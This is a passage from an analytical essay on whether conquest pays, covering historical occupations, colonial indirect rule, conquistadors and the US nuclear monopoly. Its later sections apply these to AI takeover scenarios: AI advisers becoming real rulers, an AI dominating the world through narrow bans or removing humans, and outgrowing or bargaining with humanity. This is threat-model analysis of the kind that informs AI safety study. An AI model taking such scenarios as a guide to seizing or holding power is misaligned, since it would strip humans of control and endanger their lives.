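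Angell thought that war was futile even for the winner, and that governments would go on arming until people understood this. He did not claim that war was impossible, so its outbreak in 1914 did not refute him.

A different weakness in Angell's argument is that a conqueror can tax property as well as loot it or leave it alone. The German state gained Alsace's taxpayers and conscripts, whether or not private Germans gained anything. The economist Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, replied to Angell that conquest could bring some profit, but considerably less than the war would cost.

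### The conqueror's account

A conqueror's yearly gain is

xY − C

where Y is the country's output after the conquest, x is the share he can extract and C is the cost of occupation.

Suppose a country produced 100 units a year before the war and produces 80 after it. The conqueror takes 30 per cent, or 24, and spends 10 on troops and officials, so he gains 14. Then people strike and blow up railway lines. Output falls to 70, the occupation costs 15, and his gain shrinks to 6. If many engineers and managers also flee abroad and output drops to 45, he collects 13.5 and loses 1.5 a year.

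A more ruthless conqueror might do better. If he closed the border before the engineers left and terrorised the strikers, he might keep output at 60 and take 40 per cent of it. He would then gain 9 a year, even with occupation costs of 15.

The account leaves out the cost of the war. If the war cost 100, a gain of 14 a year would repay it in about seven years and a gain of 6 in about seventeen. If the conqueror had instead invested the 100 at home at 8 per cent, he would earn 8 a year, which is more than the gain of 6. *A Modern Peace?* (2016) argues that industrial states are more peaceful for this reason.

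### Liberman's occupations

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman concluded that ruthless invaders could profit from occupying industrial societies. He examined the German occupations of both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, Japan's empire and Soviet-held Eastern Europe. Many political scientists had thought that nationalism made conquest unprofitable, because a modern population would resist until the occupation cost more than it brought in.

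Liberman thought that economic development helped an occupier. A rich country has more to take, and people who do not grow their own food must work or starve. Cameras and computer records can also help the police more than they help rebels. He considered it conservative to count a conquered country as worth half as much as a committed ally of the same size.

Occupied France is his strongest case. Germany charged France far more than the occupying army cost and used the money to buy French goods. *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2008) describes the payments as one of the largest international transfers and a significant contribution to the German war effort. An earlier version, *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, estimates that they were equivalent to a 16 per cent cut in French consumption for twenty years,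 or about three years' consumption in total. According to the 2006 draft, the Vichy government raised the money by taxing, borrowing and printing it. Germany could therefore extract a huge sum without confiscating every factory, a possibility Angell had missed.

The French economy contracted sharply during the German occupation, which lasted only four years. Japan ruled Korea for longer, from 1910 to 1945, and built up industry there as well as exploiting the country.

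Liberman found that conquest did not pay in Belgium during the First World War or at first in the Ruhr, and he blamed the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness. This explanation is hard to test unless somebody measures ruthlessness separately from its results.

### Brooks's reply

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, accepted that occupiers can often suppress resistance but questioned Liberman's choice of cases. Liberman included only cases in which the conqueror controlled a country well enough to try to extract something from it, which left out countries that resisted too fiercely to be conquered, such as Britain in 1940. The qualities that kept the Germans out of Britain might also have made it expensive to occupy.

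Brooks also denied that the Soviet empire made money. The Soviets took a great deal from East Germany just after the war but little from the rest of Eastern Europe. One estimate puts the cost of the whole empire at up to 3 per cent of Soviet national output in 1980, with 64 per cent of that spent in Eastern Europe. A 1988 report put the yearly subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion, which shocked the Soviet premier. Liberman had already argued that these countries spent more than that on their own armies, which served Soviet security. Brooks doubted those armies would have fought loyally.

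Brooks has the stronger argument about profit in this exchange. But the Soviet Union controlled Eastern Europe for more than forty years, which shows that a state can hold an unprofitable empire for decades if it values the security.

Brooks mainly argues that advanced economies have changed since the occupations Liberman studied. Multinational companies now divide production between countries, so an invader may capture a factory whose parts, designs and customers are elsewhere. In 1992 these companies' international production brought in an estimated $7 trillion in sales, compared with $3 trillion for trade between separate firms.

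Much of the wealth also depends on what people know. Skilled workers can leave, and their machines may be of little use without them. Investors will not risk money on new ideas if they expect the conqueror to confiscate the profits. Firms encourage invention by supervising their staff less closely, but an occupier has reason to watch workers more closely. Even a small effect on growth would matter in the long run. If conquest reduced growth from 3 per cent a year to 1 per cent, output after 30 years would be about 45 per cent lower than without the conquest.

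These are plausible reasons why conquest would yield less, but Brooks deduced them from how companies work and did not measure them in an occupied country. He considered none of them decisive alone and applied them only to the most advanced economies, and no one has conquered any of those since 1945. He also acknowledged that a swift invader could stop most skilled people from leaving.

### Trade and wars for territory

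Brooks's point about flight came from Richard Rosecrance, a political scientist whose book *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986) argued that states could now gain more from trade than from territory. Japan lost its empire in 1945 and then became far richer than it had ever been with one.

Another political scientist, Erik Gartzke, argued that development changes what states fight over. As a country grows richer, its soldiers' pay rises relative to the price of raw materials, so it has less reason to occupy land. But rich countries still use force to change other countries' policies and governments, so an agent could still want to defeat every rival even if conquest for profit disappeared.

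The political scientist Dan Altman found in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare since 1945, but that states continued to seize smaller areas. Defense Priorities' *So long to the capitalist peace* (2022) treats Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a refutation of the theory that economic ties prevent war. The invasion does show that economic ties don't always prevent war, but it is weaker evidence that conquest is profitable, because a government may fight for security or prestige, or miscalculate.

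Vision of Humanity, which publishes the Global Peace Index, reported in 2026 that there were 61 active conflicts involving states, the most since the Second World War. That count includes civil wars, so it does not show that conquest has become more common.

### When machines do the work

These reasons for a low yield all assume that output depends on people, who can strike, flee or work badly. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that labour and capital have so far depended on each other. Hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them. Full automation would end this dependence.

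In the earlier example, resistance and flight reduced output from 80 to 45. If machines did nearly all the work, the same resistance might reduce it only to 75. A conqueror who took 30 per cent of that and paid 15 for the occupation would gain 7.5 instead of losing 1.5. He could probably also take a larger share, because machines need power and repairs but no wages. At 60 per cent, he would gain 30.

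*AGI and war*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a strong country today has little reason to destroy a weaker one, because most of what it could gain comes from people, who are hard to control and easy to trade with. The post predicts that once AI can do their work, their wages will fall to the cost of running an AI, and most of their remaining income will come from property, which is easier to steal. A conqueror could then kill the inhabitants and replace them with copies of its own AI without losing much production or trade.

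The things worth taking would be energy, land, minerals, factories and chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that if AI removes other bottlenecks, the owners of computing power could capture most of the gains from automation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says some actors might secure minerals or sites for power stations before others recognise their importance, but by buying land or signing exclusive deals rather than by force.

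*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) shows that automation raises the rent on fixed resources only if total spending on automated goods falls. Suppose a household spends 60 of its 100 units of income on such goods, and their price halves. If it buys the same amount as before, it spends 30 and has 30 more to bid for land. If it buys three times as much, it spends 90 and has 30 less. Rent matters less to an AI that wants the energy or land for itself, since it would value them whatever people were willing to pay.

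### Supply chains and sabotage

Captured machines still need parts. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that AI depends on chips, manufacturing equipment, energy and specialised knowledge concentrated in a few places. An invader who seized a chip factory but not the suppliers of its equipment might soon be unable to run it. Brooks's point about dispersed production therefore still holds under automation, at least until the conqueror can make the missing parts itself.

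But this protects the world less as the conqueror takes more of it. Suppose a chip requires five stages of production, each in a different country, and is worth nothing unless all five are complete. A conqueror who takes four of the countries gains no chips, but taking the fifth gains them the whole industry.

Sabotage is a more lasting problem, because people can still do it when their labor is no longer useful. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that weapons costing thousands of dollars can now destroy equipment worth millions. If a rebel's drone costs $5,000 and a power transformer costs $5 million, the rebels destroy more than they spend if more than one drone in a thousand destroys a transformer. Vision of Humanity counted more than 42,000 drone strikes in 2025, up from 364 in 2018. Defenders could also wreck their own chip factories before an invader reached them.

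A conqueror with an automated economy could try to prevent sabotage by expelling or killing everyone near its machines. A human ruler who did this would lose his workforce, but an AI that did not need workers would lose much less and so have less reason for restraint.

Automated soldiers might also be less reliable than automated factories. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI benefits from orderly institutions that may not exist in war. This may make military automation harder, but a more capable AI might cope with disorder better than the systems of 2023.

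### The cheaper options

Even a profitable conquest may be worse than a deal. Suppose an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 100, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting. On average, war would leave the AI with 80 and humanity with nothing. Any agreement that gives the AI between 80 and 100 is better for both than war.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model of this kind to explain why humans and an AI might fight anyway. People may be unable to measure how capable the AI is, so the two sides may disagree about who would win. They may also be unable to trust each other's promises. If the AI expects a 99 per cent chance of winning next year, it will have a reason to demand more then, and humans who foresee this may prefer to fight now. Trade is therefore a better option than conquest only if the stronger side can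 make a promise the weaker one believes.

An agent could also try to outgrow its rivals instead of attacking them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what would happen if AI and robots could build more of themselves, so that larger economies grew faster. He uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time in years and k sets the speed of growth. Suppose k is 0.001, the leading country starts with an output of 60, and the rest of the world forms a trading bloc with 40. After 15 years the leader produces 600 and the bloc produces 100, so the leader's share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. (The formula gives the leader infinite output less than two years later, so it can describe growth only for a limited time.)

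The leader has to start with more than half of world output, or the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. It also has to stop them from copying its technology, which Forethought considers the most serious obstacle. An American AI company could earn a great deal by helping German factories build robots, but the robots would then be in Germany. A group that had seized power and controlled the whole economy could block such deals more easily than a government with many competing companies.

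A leading country could make its advantage permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so the first country to collect solar power on a large scale in space could have a far larger economy than any on Earth.

A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the LessWrong version of the essay, suggests that even a small nation could outgrow the rest if it had a large enough lead in AI and other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a severe trade embargo. But other countries would have a strong reason to do both if they saw it pulling ahead, so a country that tried to avoid war by outgrowing the others might still cause a war.

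## Dominating the world and administering it

An agent that had defeated all its rivals would not have to govern them. It could leave their laws, taxes and factories alone and step in only when somebody threatened its position. It could still be a singleton, because Bostrom's definition requires the ability to control things such as taxation, not the constant use of it. Most arguments against a single world ruler are about the difficulty of administering a very large territory, so they may not apply to an agent that only wants to dominate it.

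### What each one requires

To stay supreme, an agent has to detect possible rivals, stop them from arming, and protect its own base, which includes its weapons, its energy supply and its hold over its own forces. To administer the world, it has to allocate land, labour and materials, collect taxes, settle disputes and keep people supplied. The limits on control affect these tasks differently:

| Limit | Staying supreme | Administering |
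|---|---|---|
| Control loss | Fewer levels and simpler orders | Many levels and detailed orders |
| Disloyal subordinates | Commanders can overthrow the ruler | Officials steal revenue |
| Dispersed knowledge | Rivals hide their weapons | Nobody at the centre knows what each place needs |
| Computing a plan | Hardly matters | Matters for every industry |
| Variety of disturbances | Each route to a dangerous weapon needs a response | Each local problem needs a response |
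| Limited foresight | A new weapon may come as a surprise | So may a failed harvest |
| Message delay | Matters in a sudden attack | Leaves daily decisions to local officials |
| Overstretch | The ruler must pay for a striking force | He must also pay for officials everywhere |
| Disputed succession | Can split the ruler's forces | Disrupts government until somebody wins |
| Low returns from conquest | Matter little to a ruler who needs little revenue | Reduce the reason to govern at all |

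Control loss shows most clearly how dominating the world differs from administering it. With a span of control of 10, a force of a million inspectors and soldiers needs six steps of command, while a hierarchy of ten billion workers needs ten. If each step preserves 90 per cent of the ruler's intentions, 53 per cent reach the bottom of the smaller hierarchy and 35 per cent reach the bottom of the larger one. A ban is also easier to pass on accurately than a production plan.

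Disloyalty is a greater danger to a ruler who only wants to stay supreme than to one who also administers, because if he cuts his government down to soldiers and spies, he keeps the subordinates he has most reason to fear. A unified superintelligence would avoid this danger by using its own instances in these roles, provided they shared its goals.

Mistakes in administering the world are also easier to correct than mistakes in dominating it. An administrator who sends too much steel to a thousand towns can correct the error the next year, but a ruler who overlooks one well-armed rival may lose power before correcting the mistake.

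### Indirect rule in northern Nigeria

Colonial governments often ruled with very few officials of their own. Britain had conquered the Muslim emirates of northern Nigeria by 1903, and it governed them through their emirs, replacing those who resisted. The emirs' courts still judged disputes, and their officials still collected taxes, part of which went to the colonial government. Governing through local rulers who keep their posts in return for obedience and tribute is called indirect rule.

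*The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'* (Richens, 2009) reports that northern Nigeria had 187 British administrators in 1938 for about 12 million people, or one for every 63,852. Britain, France and Belgium together had barely 3,000 administrators for nearly 90 million Africans. These figures leave out soldiers, police and technical staff, as well as the Africans who did most of the governing. They show that a conqueror may need to supply very few administrators, though running a country takes many more people.

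*Masters of all they surveyed?*, a Times Higher Education review of the historian Anthony Kirk-Greene's book on colonial administrators, describes colonial rule as a minimal form of government that could do little beyond keeping order. Officials who tried to introduce individual rights to buy and sell land struggled because they had agreed to respect local custom, and Africans could dispute what that custom was. One official in the Gold Coast (now Ghana) complained that manufacturing new traditions had become "a rural industry".

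Colonial governments that demanded more from their subjects had more officials. The French Congo, where companies held large concessions, had one administrator for every 5,843 Africans. Richens found that differences in revenue explained about 20 per cent of the variation between colonies in administrators per head. Adding the number of European settlers, the number of wage earners and a measure of profits sent abroad raised this to 71 per cent. The comparison covers only 30 colonies, and those with more settlers may have had more officials for other reasons, such as settlers wanting more services. But it suggests that the cost of control depends on both what a ruler demands and how many people he rules.

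Indirect rule also needs local authorities to rule through. In southern Nigeria, where authority was less centralised, the number of Africans per administrator fell from 60,451 in 1912 to 44,981 in 1938, while in the north it hardly changed. But the south also had more revenue to pay for officials, and Richens found no clear link across Africa between centralised precolonial authority and the number of administrators.

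### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

A small force can sometimes take over a government and rule through it. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used three sixteenth-century conquests to argue that an AI might not need overwhelming power to take over the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, took the Aztec emperor hostage in his palace and gave orders through him. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. After killing him, the Spanish ruled mainly through another Inca, Manco, who later escaped and led a revolt that failed to retake the capital.

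Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers. He seized ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control the trade between them, and he did not try to govern the empires inland. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed this plan by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to capture Aden that year, so he could not close the Red Sea. The spice trade through it had recovered by the middle of the century.

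In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called military takeover a "diplomatic process" of convincing people to obey. A conqueror defeats his rivals one at a time, and each victory brings him allies for the next battle. Suppose an army can beat an opponent twice its size and then recruits half of the defeated soldiers. It doubles with each victory, so an army of 1,000 would grow to about a million after ten victories. But if its first two opponents, with 2,000 and 4,000 soldiers, had joined forces, they would have stopped it at the start.

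Historians have questioned how much of the conquest the conquistadors achieved themselves. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* shows that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spanish played an important but secondary role. According to a Publishers Weekly review of the book, native people were advancing their own political agendas. On this view, Cortés needed a divided population and could not have won with 500 men alone.

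Other critics think disease mattered more than strategy. An epidemic had killed the previous Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and his sons fought a civil war over the throne. Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had more resistance to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that the American empires would still have been far stronger than the Spanish on paper after losing 90 per cent of their strength. For a time he limited his conclusion to periods of chaos, but he dropped the qualification after reading three books on the subject.

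He underestimates what an epidemic does to a government. An empire that has lost its ruler, his heir and many of its officials may be unable to use the soldiers it has left. But disease cannot explain the whole conquest, because smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage.

At first the conquerors ruled indirectly. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the Spanish left most native power structures in place, worked through local elites and reused existing systems of tribute and forced labour. More direct control took a very long time. For an AI, the equivalent of a captive emperor might be a government that relied on its advice. AI Impacts suggests that humans with AI advisers might defeat humans without them, and that the advisers might then become the real rulers, using the people who obeyed them to put down those who did not.

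### The American nuclear monopoly

Between July 1945 and August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not take control of the Soviet Union or stop the Soviets from building their own.

One reason is that the American advantage was smaller than it sounds. The chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* estimates that there were 2 American warheads in 1945, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives 6, 110 and 235 for the same years. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry the weapons, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In a simulated attack ordered late that year, no bomber crew hit its target. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, and American planners thought it could overrun Western Europe within two to six months.

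Even a successful attack might not have given the United States control. In 1949 an American military study, the Harmon Report, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. It also predicted that the attacks would not break the population's will to fight and might strengthen it.

American leaders were also unwilling to start a war. In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, Gentile (2000) found that several senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could attack the United States, but preventive war never became official policy. General Orvil Anderson lost his post as head of the Air War College after publicly recommending it in 1950. In 1946, the United States had proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal.

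In June 1948 the Soviets cut the land routes between Berlin and the western zones of Germany. They did not seriously interfere with the aircraft that supplied the city, and in 1949 they lifted the blockade without having stopped the creation of a West German state. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes their caution partly to fear of the American bomb, but acknowledges little direct evidence that they considered the bomb in their decisions about Berlin. The American nuclear monopoly may have limited what Stalin was willing to do in a crisis, but it did not let the United States dictate his policy, and he had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

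The United States never dominated the world, because it could not defeat or prevent every challenge. Its nuclear monopoly therefore shows that a powerful new weapon is not enough for supremacy, but it is weak evidence about an AI that had thousands of such weapons and was willing to use them.

### Three kinds of AI ruler

An AI that achieved supremacy could leave human institutions running and enforce only a few prohibitions, such as bans on building rival AIs, making certain weapons or attacking its computers. Parliaments could still set taxes, companies could decide what to sell, and people could make the local decisions that Hayek thought no planner could make. The AI would need machines to watch laboratories and computer centres and destroy anything banned that it found there, but it would not need the knowledge required to plan an economy, such as how many shoes a town needs.

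If the AI instead directed everything, it would face all the difficulties in the right-hand column of the table. But it would gain some security, because a rebel would find it harder to hide a weapons factory if the AI ran every factory and tracked every delivery. If detailed control proved too wasteful, the AI could give up some of it without giving up its supremacy. The difficulty of central planning would therefore make the AI's rule inefficient long before it made the AI vulnerable, unless people could use the resulting disorder to arm themselves.

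An AI that removed humans would have nobody to tax, judge or persuade, and no human rebels to find. Indirect rule would be impossible but also unnecessary. The limits that come from people's separate interests and hidden knowledge would disappear, though the AI's own instances might still conflict with each other.

An AI that dominated the world would still have to run its own mines, power stations and factories. Chips need power and spare parts, power stations need turbines, and turbine factories need steel. If a tenth of the AI's machines wore out each year and its factories could replace only 8 per cent of the total, its economy would shrink by 2 per cent a year and lose half its machines in about 34 years. An AI that depended on human technicians would therefore have a strong reason to keep them alive until machines could do all their work, including repairing and replacing other machines.

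Errors in planning and slow communication could also limit the size of the AI's economy. But the AI would have no competitor forcing it to grow, and it would not need to supply food, homes or schools. It could keep its economy at a size it could manage, and diseconomies of scale would then limit its output without threatening its rule.

### Whether enforcement stays narrow

A ruler that enforces only a few prohibitions seems to escape most of the limits on control, but enforcement may take more work over time. People who want to challenge the ruler will hide their work, and new technology may give them more ways to hide it. Bostrom's example is cryptography, which could make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control.

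Suppose 20 groups each begin a secret weapons programme that takes four years, and the ruler has a 50 per cent chance of discovering each programme in any year. The chance that at least one group succeeds is about 72 per cent. If more thorough inspections raise the yearly chance of discovery to 85 per cent, the risk falls to about 1 per cent. But if new technology shortens each programme to one year, the risk rises to 96 per cent. To bring it back to 1 per cent, the ruler would need a 99.95 per cent chance of discovering each programme within the year.

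A ruler can also expand what it forbids. After the Second World War, some American planners wanted to redefine aggression. Gentile quotes a report, written mainly by Anderson, which argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy America. An official evaluation of the 1946 atomic tests also called for redefining aggression so that the United States could strike first. A ruler who follows this reasoning moves from banning attacks to banning weapons, then to banning the equipment that could make them. If ordinary laboratories or computers can do the same work, the ruler has to supervise much of the economy.

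How much of the economy a ruler must supervise to stop rivals depends on whether dangerous technologies have a bottleneck. If a rival AI needs advanced chips that only a few factories can make, the ruler can take over those factories and leave the rest of the economy alone. If people can build one from ordinary computers, the ruler has to watch computers everywhere. This requires far more information, but the ruler still doesn't have to decide what each computer's owner should produce.

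The ruler could also keep its task small by staying far stronger than its subjects. The Tokugawa shoguns left the lords to govern their own domains, and this became fatal only when some lords acquired modern foreign weapons. An AI that improved its defences faster than people could invent new weapons could ignore many projects that would once have threatened it. If its lead shrank, it would have to inspect or forbid more of what people did, and the difficulties of administration would matter again.
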